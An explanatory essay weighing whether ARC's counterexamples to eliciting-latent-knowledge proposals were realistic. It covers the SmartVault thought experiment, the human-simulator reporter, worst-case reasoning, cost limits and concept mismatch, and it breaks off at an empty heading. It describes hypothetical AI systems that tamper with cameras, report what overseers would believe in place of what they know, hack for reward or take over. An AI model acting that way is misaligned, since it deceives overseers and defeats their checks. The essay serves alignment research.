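# Were the counterexamples to eliciting-latent-knowledge proposals realistic?

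## The problem, the two reporters and the builder–breaker game

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that its observers cannot see. The name comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded to do theoretical research on AI safety. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) went through a series of training methods that might solve the problem and described a situation in which each would fail. ARC then ran a prize contest for outside proposals and, in its *ELK prize results* (2022), answered most of them in the same way. The situations were imagined, and readers have disagreed about whether they were realistic enough to count as counterexamples.

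A small version of the problem already appears in chatbots. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) begins with a language model that answers a question about breaking a mirror with "seven years of bad luck". The same model would probably call this a superstition if asked whether it was one. It has the right answer, but it was trained to continue text plausibly, and plausible text about breaking mirrors mentions bad luck.

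### The SmartVault

In Christiano and colleagues' toy story, a building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors, locks and traps. The owner does not know how to operate them well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI does it. The AI's central part is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch some of the forecast videos and rate them, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor and picks the one whose forecast this second model rates highest.

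A person can follow a short sequence of actions, such as shutting a door on a burglar. The best sequences may be far too long and intricate to follow, so the person can judge them only by the video. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the thief takes the diamond and a photograph of it is left taped over the camera lens. The video looks perfect, so it rates as well as one in which the vault stopped the thief. If fooling the camera is easier than stopping thieves, the search will find plans that fool the camera.

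The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it. An owner who keeps adding sensors ends up defending the diamond against the vault itself, and a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat any set of sensors.

They look to the predictor instead. If the camera will keep showing a diamond only because a photograph covers the lens, the predictor can forecast that image reliably only if something in its internal computation reflects the photograph. In this limited sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They propose adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter truthfully answered "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

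The simplest way to train a reporter starts with a weak AI running the vault. Its plans are easy to follow and its attempts at tampering are clumsy, so people can confidently answer questions about them. Engineers train the reporter on those answers and hope it stays truthful when a much stronger AI takes over. Christiano and colleagues find this hope reasonable at first sight, since the predictor already understands the scene and the reporter only has to put that understanding into words.

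### Two reporters that pass the same test

To describe how the hope could fail, ARC modeled the inside of a predictor as a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. Inference means using the known values of some nodes to calculate how likely different values of the others are.

A simple example is a net with three nodes: whether a thief has taken the diamond, whether a photograph covers the lens, and whether the picture shows a diamond. Arrows run from the first two to the third. Theft happens one time in ten, a photograph covers the lens one time in a hundred regardless of theft, and the picture shows a diamond whenever either the real one or the photograph is in view. A viewer who sees a diamond on the screen can reason backwards to the chance of theft. The picture shows a diamond with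 probability 0.9 (no theft) plus 0.1 × 0.01 (a theft behind a photograph), or 0.901, so the chance that the diamond is gone is 0.001 / 0.901, about one in 900. The viewer reasonably concludes that the diamond is safe, but is wrong in the rare case where a photograph hides a theft.

In ARC's test case, the predictor does inference in a very large net whose nodes might stand for anything from the diamond's location to the voltage on a wire. People do inference in a different net. A reporter has to get from the predictor's net to an answer in human terms, and it can do so in two ways.

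The direct translator is the reporter that ARC wants. It answers questions by converting what the predictor represents into human concepts. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point with the diamond and checks which human category that location belongs to.

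The human simulator is the reporter that ARC fears. It takes only the footage, the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that belief. In the taped-photograph case, the predictor's net may give theft a probability close to 1. The direct translator then reports a theft, while the human simulator repeats the viewer's one-in-900 calculation and reports that all is well.

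The simple training method cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. Let *h*(*x*) be the answer that a person gives after watching case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the answer that follows from the predictor's internal state. People supply the labels, so the training loss measures how far a reporter's answers are from *h*(*x*). The human simulator outputs *h*(*x*), so its loss is zero. The direct translator outputs *t*(*x*), but the training set contains only cases that people can judge correctly, and on those cases *t*(*x*) equals *h*(*x*) whenever the predictor also has the facts right. The direct translator's loss is then zero too. The two reporters give different answers only later, on plans that people cannot follow.

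Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel five cases, the human simulator copies all five errors and keeps its perfect score, while the direct translator loses points for being right. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside and assume correct labels. They think there are plausible ways to reduce the error rate, and that the problem is hard enough without errors.

Both terms remain in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) applies them to present-day language models and describes the gap between what a model represents and what it says as empirical, not purely theoretical. It cites studies in which researchers could tell from a model's internal activations whether a statement was true, even when the text was misleading. These findings are good support for ELK's premise that models hold knowledge they do not state, but they do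 not settle the separate and more contested question of whether training would produce a human simulator.

### The rules of the game

ARC's way of working predates the ELK report. In Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) it consists of alternating between two activities, thinking up an algorithm and thinking up a plausible story about how it goes wrong. The ELK report turns this into a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. Such a case is a counterexample. A round has five steps, and the vault has already supplied one complete round:

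1. The builder proposes a training method: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case: the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that case: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead: the human simulator.
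5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, either by pressing for details until an inconsistency shows up or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument at step five, the breaker must propose a new case. If the breaker wins, the builder must propose a new method, though the builder can often revise the description of the desired reporter first. ARC would welcome the game ending either with a method that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments, or with a case so hard to solve that it casts doubt on whether ELK is possible.

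Much of this stays informal. A builder may start with only a rough idea, and the breaker then tries to defeat every method of that type at once. If this proves difficult, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal, confident that someone could formalize it. If a counterexample proved hard to make precise, they would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

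Step five matters most to anyone who finds the counterexamples far-fetched, but it helps the builder less than it seems to. Under ARC's worst-case standard, a method must not fail in any possible case, however unlikely, so the builder can't dismiss a counterexample as improbable and has to find something closer to a contradiction. Christiano describes one such objection that succeeded for a while. In *My research methodology*, he imagines an AI that predicts camera footage by simulating the world at the level of atoms. This story failed on inspection because the computer would have to run a detailed simulation of a world that contained the computer. But the same difficulty came back when Christiano replaced the atomic model with one that was merely lower-level than the human model, or just alien to it.

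### What counts as a failure

For the breaker to win, Christiano and colleagues require a case in which the reporter gives an unambiguously bad answer even though the model has the latent knowledge to give a better one, so a trick question does not count. They split this requirement into three conditions.

The model has to understand the question, and it counts as understanding it if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved, such as "diamond" and "still in the room".

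The answer has to be plainly wrong. The question should concern something concrete that people understand, even if they could never follow the events that led to it, and the situation should be typical. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is a fair case, but a thief replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years is not, because people could argue endlessly over whether it is still the same diamond.

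Finally, the model has to know that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. Christiano and colleagues use a checklist for knowledge because they have no formal definition. One item requires that some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking helps explain why the AI predicts well. They leave the final decision to human judgment and argue that this does little harm for now, since the methods proposed so far fail in cases where nobody would doubt that the model knows.

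These three conditions concern the question and the answer. They protect the builder from quibbles about words, but they don't require the imagined predictor to resemble a network that anyone has trained.

### From better data to regularizers

The two reporters tie because of the labels, so ARC first looked for better labels. One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to deceive other people who are watching. The operator knows the plan and can label it correctly even when the watchers are fooled. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while a watcher checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the watcher now loses points because it misses the flaw. The breaker replies with a more diligent simulator, which reasons as well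 as it can with human concepts, so it checks all hundred flaws and always agrees with the operator. It still fails when a superhuman AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person has ever understood.

People could learn such facts, perhaps with AI assistants to speed up the science. The breaker replies that training an AI that can explain a discovery may take far more computation than training one that merely uses it. That would fail ARC's requirement of competitiveness, which is that a solution should need only a little more computation than training the same AI without it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how a protein folds and one that can also explain why it folds that way. The most radical suggestion is for people to adopt whichever Bayes net predicts the footage best, whether or not ordinary science would have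 led them to it. But the best net might have no node for "diamond", in which case people who adopted it could not use it to label anything beyond the footage itself. ARC calls such a difference in concepts an ontology mismatch.

After each improvement, the breaker could still describe a simulator of the best-informed person the budget allowed. Christiano and colleagues concluded that data alone would not be enough and turned to regularizers. A regularizer is a penalty that engineers add to the training objective to favour one kind of reporter over another that fits the data equally well. Training then minimizes *L*(*r*) + *λR*(*r*) over reporters *r*, where *L* is the loss on the labelled questions, *R* is the penalty and *λ* sets its weight. The direct translator and the human simulator have the same *L*, so training favours whichever has the lower *R*.

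Everyday machine learning already relies on regularization in a similar way. A reporter that answers correctly in every year but 2022, and in 2022 says "banana", would fit any data from 2021, and ARC expects realistic regularization to rule it out. The human simulator is harder to rule out because it does what people did to produce the labels, which was to look at videos and draw conclusions, so it is not an arbitrary rule. ARC therefore looked for a structural feature of the human simulator, such as size or running time, that it could penalize. It found a counterexample to each penalty it tried, though it considered some of these counterexamples much weaker than others.

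Sceptics object that the counterexamples depend on minds that nobody will build. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) grants part of this. Christiano wrote that real networks would not learn the simple procedures in his stories, and Mark Xu wrote in the discussion under *ARC's first technical report* that real people probably do not use Bayes nets. ARC replies that a method fit for messy, realistic AI has no good reason to fail on a simple one, and that messiness is unlikely to make honest reporters any easier to train. The two sides disagree about whether it matters if a method fails only in such a simple case.

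## What a counterexample had to show

Whether a proposal's failure in a simple, invented case matters depends on how the case is unrealistic. A case can be unrealistic in at least four ways: it can be self-contradictory, physically impossible, improbable, or unlike any present system. Of these, only the first two disqualify a counterexample under ARC's rules.

### Four senses of "unrealistic"

A counterexample fails if it contradicts itself, as Christiano's story about the atom-by-atom simulation did. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to look for more such contradictions. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the post that opened the contest, listed nine features of a world in which existing methods would fail. Entrants had to propose a method that works when all nine hold, or argue that some of them are impossible or inconsistent with each other. Two of the nine seem to conflict,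 since the predictor's Bayes net is as large as the breaker likes, yet its description is shorter than that of the human net. ARC's answer was that a few simple physical laws can drive an enormous simulation.

A counterexample also fails if its case is consistent but physically impossible, for example because it needs more computation than any machine could perform. Christiano and colleagues ruled out a human simulator that draws every correct conclusion a person's concepts allow, because it would have to break the cipher if the footage showed an encrypted message. They then used a simulator that reasons only well enough to match the direct translator on the training questions.

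Under the worst-case standard, a possible counterexample counts against a proposal even if it is very unlikely. Christiano and colleagues write that a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so a training method must not fail on it, "regardless of how likely that is". They say they are more open to "weird" counterexamples, meaning plausible but unlikely ones, than Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whose approach is otherwise similar.

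Finally, a counterexample may describe an AI unlike any that exists today. ARC does not accept this as a defence either, since it wants a method that will still work on systems nobody has built. The one exception is an AI that is too weak. In *My research methodology*, Christiano sees no need to solve alignment for a model that cannot use natural language or roughly understand what people want, so a builder may dismiss a counterexample that relies on one.

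Likelihood does matter in judging whether training would produce the bad reporter. ARC set aside the "banana" reporter because training was unlikely to produce it, not because it contradicted anything. In the contest post, ARC also let entrants argue that a model would not realistically learn a feared behaviour, for instance because a penalty would work against it. The builder can therefore object that training would not produce the bad reporter given the predictor the breaker describes, but not that the predictor probably won't think that way.

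### The argument, premise by premise

Whenever ARC rejects a method, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. An acceptable method works in every possible case.
2. The breaker's case is possible.
3. The method fails in the breaker's case.
4. Therefore the method is not acceptable.

To rule out a method, a counterexample had to show only one possible case in which the method fails.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny one of them. Someone who finds a contradiction in the case denies that it is possible. Someone who thinks that training would find the direct translator denies that the method fails. A critic who only calls the case improbable denies neither claim, but objects to the demand that a method work in every possible case. That demand is a decision about what sort of method to look for, not a claim about AI.

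A method that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has "defeated" with a counterexample may still work on every AI that anyone builds, because a counterexample shows only that the method could fail. When ARC opened the contest, it wrote that situations like those in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". In ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano replied to ideas from four other researchers and wrote, "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible." He thought it would also be interesting to look for the most probable failures and estimate their probability, but said he was definitely not doing that. He allowed that the hopes behind the four researchers' ideas might hold in practice.

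### Why not settle for the likely cases?

ARC would reject a method even if its overall chance of failure were one in a billion. An engineer would normally want to know how often a method fails, and almost anyone would be satisfied with a rate that low.

Christiano and colleagues describe two hopes of this kind among optimists. One is that ELK will be easy, because a reporter trained on simple questions will also answer hard ones honestly and the ontology mismatch will never really come up. The other is that people will need only weaker AIs, whose work they can still check piece by piece, and that these AIs will then help solve the problem for stronger ones.

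ARC's main reason for not relying on such hopes is that failure might come suddenly. A method that works on AI of human ability could stop working soon afterwards, before anyone can develop another. This is a particular danger for methods that depend on AI being unable to outsmart people. Researchers might also find the failure hard to study, and get no clear warning of it, until the risk was very close. If so, nobody can estimate *P*(*s*) well by watching present systems, because they do not show the cases that matter most.

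ARC's other reason is speed, since a researcher can test many methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one. A simple invented case is also easier to reason about than a messy network. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works in the worst case, if one exists, might be easier to design than one that only works in practice.

The fear of sudden failure is a reason to want a worst-case method before anyone builds very powerful AI. The gain in speed is only a reason to do research this way, and doesn't justify discarding a method that fails in theory. Christiano and colleagues seem to agree, since they expect that a best-guess attempt at ELK in practice would use many of the ideas they had found counterexamples to.

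#### Adversaries and accidents

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separated several reasons for assuming the worst that people tend to confuse. One reason is that an AI that wants to get past its overseers will look for any gap they have left, so closing most of the gaps achieves little. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, has no such aim. The risk there depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training could produce. Shlegeris reasons that if half of those models are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is one half.

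In the SmartVault story, this distinction separates the search for a plan from the training of the predictor and reporter. The vault's search procedure tries many plans and picks the one that rates highest. If one plan in 100,000 fools both the cameras and the reporter, and such plans get the top ratings, a random search through a million plans meets at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^1,000,000, or about 99.995 percent, so their rarity gives almost no protection. If instead one training run in 100,000 produces a human simulator, a developer who trains a single reporter has a one in 100,000 chance of getting it. Assuming the worst is therefore a sound way to forecast which plan the search will pick, but not which predictor or reporter training will produce.

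For the predictor and the reporter, the worst-case standard needs a different defence, which Shlegeris takes from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message, even though they don't believe this is usually so. The assumption is simple to work with, and a cipher that is secure under it also protects messages that nobody tries to read. The same reasoning applies to methods in general. Let *f*(*m*, *s*) measure how well method *m* does in case *s*. The minimum of *f* over all cases is never higher than its average, whatever probabilities the cases have. A method that is good enough in the worst case is therefore good enough on average, and its designer doesn't have to estimate the probabilities.

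The drawback is that no such method may exist. One machine learning researcher, who had written a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, told Shlegeris that most such assumptions make a problem impossible. He expected many experimentally grounded assumptions to hold all the way to human-level AI. A well-known precedent in machine learning is the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning procedure predicts well in every possible world.

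Some worst-case goals are achievable, which weakens the precedent. No procedure can guarantee good predictions, but some can guarantee low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best of a given set of strategies would have done. ELK resembles the low-regret goal because it only requires the AI to report what it knows. In a harder world, the AI still doesn't have to answer questions it cannot work out. This makes a worst-case solution conceivable but doesn't prove that one exists. In the ELK report, Christiano put the chance at about 50 percent.

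#### A defence with numbers attached

Christiano has since argued from probabilities too. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he explains why he has gone back to lead the organisation, which now tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour and to use these explanations to detect and correct misalignment. He guesses there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan for that situation, and gives it roughly a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

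This argument is more ordinary than the one from 2021. It justifies preparing for a minority of outcomes based on the size of that minority and how much the preparation might help. It also implies that existing methods could, in principle, be enough in 70 to 80 percent of outcomes. But the estimate covers alignment and control methods in general, and Christiano doesn't give one for the ELK counterexamples.

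Christiano has also changed his argument about warnings. In 2021 the worry was that clear signs of failure might come too late. By 2026 AI systems were already taking unintended actions to succeed at their tasks, and Christiano writes that he would not bet on these failures leading people to fix the problem. He thinks a model that tries to hack into a company for reward and one that tries to take over a government need not differ in any interesting way except that the second is smarter. Others draw the opposite lesson from the same years, arguing that people can fail at alignment many times and still recover, much as engineers learn from a bridge that falls down. The answer depends on whether the early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones for people to learn from them.

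### The limit on cost

Some of ARC's counterexamples count only because of the rule on competitiveness. The rule limits how much extra computation a solution can add to training. It also requires the resulting AI to run about as fast, and do its original job about as well, as the same AI trained without the solution, which ARC calls the unaligned benchmark. Ideally, the extra computation would also grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs.

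The rule exists because someone would probably build dishonest AI if honest AI were much more expensive. Christiano and colleagues want to remove that temptation even in a very pessimistic situation, where AI systems that nobody understands are also by far the most useful. The rule is thus a worst-case assumption about developers. People assume little global coordination, as cryptographers assume an eavesdropper, so that their solutions will hold even in the worst case. Shlegeris notes that much of the interest in competitive solutions does not come from a belief that useful coordination will be entirely absent.

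The rule matters most in the case against AI-assisted science. In the contest post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it expected that people could eventually understand what the predictor knows, given enough time or enough help from AI, but not within the available budget. Suppose training the benchmark costs *C*, and bringing human understanding up to the predictor's level costs 10*C*. A developer who paid the 10*C* might get correct labels for every plan, but ARC would still reject the method because it costs ten times as much as training the benchmark.

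Another proposal was to reward the predictor for using concepts that people can recognise, to prevent an ontology mismatch. ARC replied that the best predictor might be incomprehensible, in which case a developer who skipped this step would end up with a better product. The proposal might work in practice if the loss in performance were small and developers agreed not to take the more dangerous approach, but ARC was not looking for a solution that depended on those conditions.

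The proposer then wondered why the same complaint did not rule out every method, since every method takes some resources. The answer depended on which part of the system needed them. ARC hoped that training the reporter would take perhaps a tenth of the resources needed to train the predictor. If the predictor takes *C*, doubling the reporter's share raises the total from 1.1*C* to 1.2*C*, while doubling the predictor's raises it to 2.1*C*. A builder can therefore add a fair amount to the reporter's training but can change very little about how the predictor learns.

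One reader asked whether ARC would consider ELK solved if computation were unlimited, since the counterexample to AI-assisted science relies on limited computation and the method might succeed without that limit. ARC guessed that helping people understand more would still fail, at least without a lot of further work, but that the failure would be less obvious and the counterexamples "weirder". Another reader asked for any method that solves ELK, even one with unacceptable drawbacks. ARC replied that a developer willing to make the AI less capable could train it to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen. For an AI that keeps its superhuman ability, ARC knew of no method whose only fault was the resources it required, and thought that finding one would probably mean being most of the way to a solution.

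ARC did not regard cost as the only obstacle, but its clean counterexample to AI-assisted science depends on a limited budget. Without that limit, ARC offered a guess instead of a counterexample. A critic who believes that developers would pay heavily for safety, or that governments would make them, has good reason to be unpersuaded by that counterexample.

### Who has to prove what

In his reply to the four researchers, Christiano put "the burden of proof on the builder", who has to show that a feared failure is impossible, even if it seems absurd. The remark concerns one of his more extravagant stories. The builder suggests adding sensors until any tampering shows up. Christiano answers that the AI might secretly have built an army of tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with imitations. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make a cracking sound and produce a yolk.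 He adds that this is a problem only if the overseer notices nothing suspicious about the actions that build the army.

Christiano had stated the same standard in the comments on *My research methodology*, writing that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, which he called a pretty low bar. A commenter asked how this differed from what they called ordinary paranoia, in which a researcher is satisfied only when they can't think of any logically and physically possible failure. Christiano saw little difference. He expected the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible as research went on, until it was obviously not worth worrying about.

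This low bar leaves a gap in the argument against a method. The argument assumes that the breaker's case is possible, but the burden of proof requires only that nobody has shown it to be impossible. For example, nobody could rule out a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, even though a counterexample was never possible.

ARC tries to close the gap by demanding more detail. Christiano considers a story plausible if there is some plausible way to fill in everything it leaves out. He starts by describing the kind of model that training produced, why it behaves well on the training data and why it later does harm, and he gives the story up if the details conflict. He can add detail only a limited number of times, since nobody can write out a billion parameters by hand or specify everything about the world. Christiano concedes that theorists who study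 algorithms have an easier task, because they can specify every point and line of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah tested this procedure with a story that would defeat any method. In the story, the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in every other circumstance, and then the overlooked one arises. Christiano accepted this as a starting point but wanted to know what about the rule and the circumstance made the AI kill people. He agreed that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion. Shah liked the methodology but doubted he could apply it himself, because it required so much intuition.

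Asking for detail is a good way to test a story about how something works, but a poor way to test a story that says something cannot be done. The atom-by-atom simulation failed because it made definite claims about a machine, and two of them contradicted each other. Christiano and colleagues come close to admitting the limits of this test in a footnote about AI-assisted science. They write that if a builder kept asking whether people could learn some feature of the world by doing one thing or another, and the breaker simply answered "no" each time, it is not clear how the builder would find a contradiction.

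The breaker claims that the predictor uses some fact *k* that no research programme *x* within the budget would reveal to people. The breaker can answer "no" to one programme after another without contradicting an earlier answer. To refute the claim, the builder needs a programme that works, but neither player can show on paper whether a programme works, because that depends on research nobody has carried out, on a predictor nobody has built. Under ARC's rules, the builder loses when neither player can settle the question.

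The builder has two other moves. One is to argue generally that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, which Christiano and colleagues accept would undermine the counterexample. The other is to point out an important property of human learning that is lost when ARC models a person as a Bayes net, and to insist on a new case that includes it. Both moves are fair, but they leave all the work to the builder. A more balanced rule would also require the breaker to produce a small artificial world with a specified learner and way of doing research, so that anyone could calculate the resources each would need. ARC took a step in that direction for some of its other counterexamples with a worked example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules.

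Without such a model, the argument against AI-assisted science shows less than the word "counterexample" suggests. ARC had good reason to doubt that science could keep pace with gradient descent with the same resources. That doubt is enough for a research group deciding which idea to try next, but it would be a weak reason for a developer to abandon a method that was otherwise working.

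## Would an AI think so differently from people?

ARC's case against AI-assisted science works only if the predictor has knowledge that people could not easily acquire. How likely that is depends on how differently the predictor and people represent the world. ARC's test case assumes that both reason by inference in Bayes nets, and it allows the two nets to share almost no nodes. ARC never defended the Bayes nets as realistic, but it worries that powerful AI could have concepts very unlike human ones.

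### Bayes nets as a stand-in for minds

Christiano and colleagues expect any model that engineers actually train to reason messily. It might exploit rough correlations, use different models in different situations, make logical deductions, keep learning as it runs, or do something nobody has thought of. They chose Bayes nets because it is easy to see what a Bayes-net predictor knows and what an honest reporter would say about it.

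One reader objected that engineers seldom use gradient descent to learn Bayes nets. Gradient descent adjusts numbers in small steps, while an arrow between two nodes is either there or not, so it is unclear how gradient descent would find a good arrangement of arrows. ARC answered that the engineers in its story train an ordinary neural network, whose internal computation happens to approximate inference in a Bayes net. ARC did not think this particularly realistic either, but thought that if ELK fails in such a simple case, it will probably fail in messier, realistic ones too.

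Another reader was more concerned that ARC modelled people as Bayes nets. The direct translator fills in the nodes of a human Bayes net, yet ARC had given reasons only for modelling the AI this way. ARC replied by appealing to the worst case: beings who reason with Bayes nets are possible, and an alignment method should not fail in their world. The reader then asked whether Bayes nets were the worst case, since ARC also held that messier minds would make ELK no easier. ARC accepted that harder cases may exist. Bayes nets are only the breaker's first case, and a builder who solved ELK for them would then face others. The builder may also rely on human abilities that a Bayes net leaves out, as some of ARC's own methods do when they let people learn from experiments.

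ARC's expectation about messy cases is a claim about probability, so the worst-case standard cannot support it. Christiano and colleagues offer some separate support by arguing that a messy predictor would probably still do something like Bayes-net inference for part of its work, and would then pose the same difficulty along with others. ARC also tried other simple minds, including one that deduces conclusions from a set of axioms, and found that similar counterexamples applied. The arguments carry over directly to richer probabilistic models, but less obviously to minds that are not Bayesian at all.

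The weak point in ARC's inference from simple cases to real networks is that a simplified case can leave out features that help the builder as well as features that get in the way. Suppose a method works because real networks learn from human writing and so keep a usable representation of "diamond". A Bayes net without a diamond node would defeat this method, but that failure would be little evidence about networks that do have the representation. Christiano and colleagues find it odd that a reporter could work for realistic predictors and fail for a simple one, but it could happen in this way. The inference holds only if whatever causes the failure in the simple case is also present in real networks, and the breaker has to argue this separately for each counterexample.

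ARC also concedes, in a footnote, that messiness may change when a problem appears. In its caricature, which uses invented numbers, a method might work on a pure Bayes net of up to 10⁹ parameters and on a messy AI of up to 10¹², because most of the messy AI's parameters do not belong to any single model of the world. If developers doubled the size of their models every year, this thousandfold difference would make the method last about ten years longer than the simple case suggests. The delay doesn't count under the worst-case standard, but it would matter a great deal to a developer. It also has a drawback, because the method would pass its tests for all those years before failing, which is how ARC fears alignment methods will fail.

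### Three kinds of mismatch

ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching an AI's concepts to human ones. It is a special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds to the human one. The difficulty is finding the correspondence. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this was 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Much of the rest concerns predictors that contain learning or goal-directed processes of their own.

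The usual example of a mismatch is a predictor that works at a lower level than people do. People describe the world in terms of solid objects and flowing liquids while the AI uses atoms, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. These examples are simple, but Christiano and colleagues do not think this kind of mismatch is very likely. If it did happen, they say, ordinary science would be unusually well suited to handling it, because people could track how the new structures make up the old ones. A suitable regularizer would also have a relatively good chance of picking out the right translation.

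A predictor could instead work at a higher level, making long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any particular person believes or wants. It would still have to predict what individuals say, so a translation into facts about individuals should exist. But if that translation is roundabout, training may produce the human simulator instead.

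ARC worries most about "messy" mismatches, which fit neither description. The AI's methods of thinking might be hard to separate from its beliefs about particular things, or it might reason from a web of correlations that has no levels. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with large language models, inside which researchers recognise some structures and computations but not many others. The unfamiliar parts may be human concepts that nobody has yet identified, or they may be alien, with no short explanation. ARC also thought that models might become harder to understand as they passed human ability.

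The mismatch that ARC describes best is one it considers unlikely. It can hardly describe the one it fears most, and Christiano and colleagues say that people lack the language to talk easily about such models. ARC tests a story by adding details until something conflicts. A mismatch with few details has little that could conflict, so finding no conflict is weak evidence that it could occur. ARC does not claim much more than that. It also finds it plausible that AI will think in mostly familiar terms, and only denies that anyone knows enough to be confident of this optimistic view.

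A mismatch matters more when a human concept is a more complicated function of the AI's internal state. In the easiest case, one neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and researchers can find it by searching. In the hardest case, identifying "diamond" in the network takes a more complex procedure than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter that complex can easily make up whatever structure the researchers hope to find.

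People may be able to understand a predictor even if its concepts are very different from theirs. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who simulate our universe and hand over the code, with enough computing power to run it. Working out the rules in that code unaided might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could run the simulation and look for themselves in it, and the right match between code and everyday life might "click into place" within a few years. ARC did not want to depend on this. It wanted a procedure that would let people tell that a match was correct for any predictor, but it had none.

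### Gradient descent against science

People could also close the gap by learning the AI's concepts. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean any way people improve their picture of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. People doing science make changes they understand, while gradient descent makes any change that reduces prediction error, whether or not anyone could understand it. Because the two processes take different steps, there is no reason to expect them to acquire the same knowledge from the same amount of computation, and either might need less computation for a particular kind of knowledge.

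The counterexample to AI-assisted science therefore requires only one piece of knowledge that gradient descent acquires much more easily than science does, even if science is not worse in general. The AI running the vault must be able to use that knowledge to defeat the sensors without leaving any sign that a well-informed person would notice. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which large networks predict living systems well, but people can say nothing about the networks except that their predictions are good.

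Some of ARC's three kinds of mismatch support this counterexample better than others. Where the AI only works at a lower physical level, ARC thinks science has a good chance of keeping up. Yet its main example of undetectable tampering exploits an unknown fact about the physics of transistors, and a critic can fairly reply that people are good at discovering facts of this sort. The argument is stronger for messy knowledge, such as a vast set of weak correlations that predict well together but that no one could state as a theory.

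If science could keep up with gradient descent with little extra effort, ELK would be much less important. People could learn enough to judge plans for the vault directly, and a reporter would only save them some work. ARC is interested in ELK partly because gradient descent might get ahead of science.

### The case for shared concepts

The opposing view is that capable learners in the same world end up with similar concepts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the hypothesis, describes an abstraction as a relatively compact summary of the information that matters for prediction. An abstraction is natural if a wide variety of minds can be expected to converge on it. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, separates the claim that minds learn similar concepts from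 the further claim that a particular piece of mathematics about redundant information describes those concepts. Minds could still learn similar concepts even if that mathematics did not describe them.

Wentworth applied the idea to the SmartVault in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* (February 2022). The frames of the video resemble each other because the same diamond appears in all of them, so a small flaw visible in one frame will also be visible in others. The aim is to find a summary of everything that many frames share, such that most frames are roughly independent of each other given that summary. The summary includes the diamond's shape, its position and the lighting. If a screen in front of the camera later shows a simulated diamond without the flaw, the summary has to include a second diamond. This could reveal the trick, because the predictor's own forecasts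 would distinguish between the two diamonds.

Wentworth names several gaps in the method. The summary mixes the wall, the diamond and the lighting, and the mathematics for separating them was unfinished. A perfect simulation would not stand out, because it would have the same flaw as the real diamond. An efficient predictor might also be "lazy" and never compute what happens behind the screen, because it only has to forecast the picture. Wentworth suggested using the physics the predictor has learned to simulate the hidden events. A lazy predictor is also a problem for ARC's breaker, who has to show that the model knows its answer is wrong. A predictor that never computed where the diamond is may not have that knowledge to report.

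#### When a translation must exist

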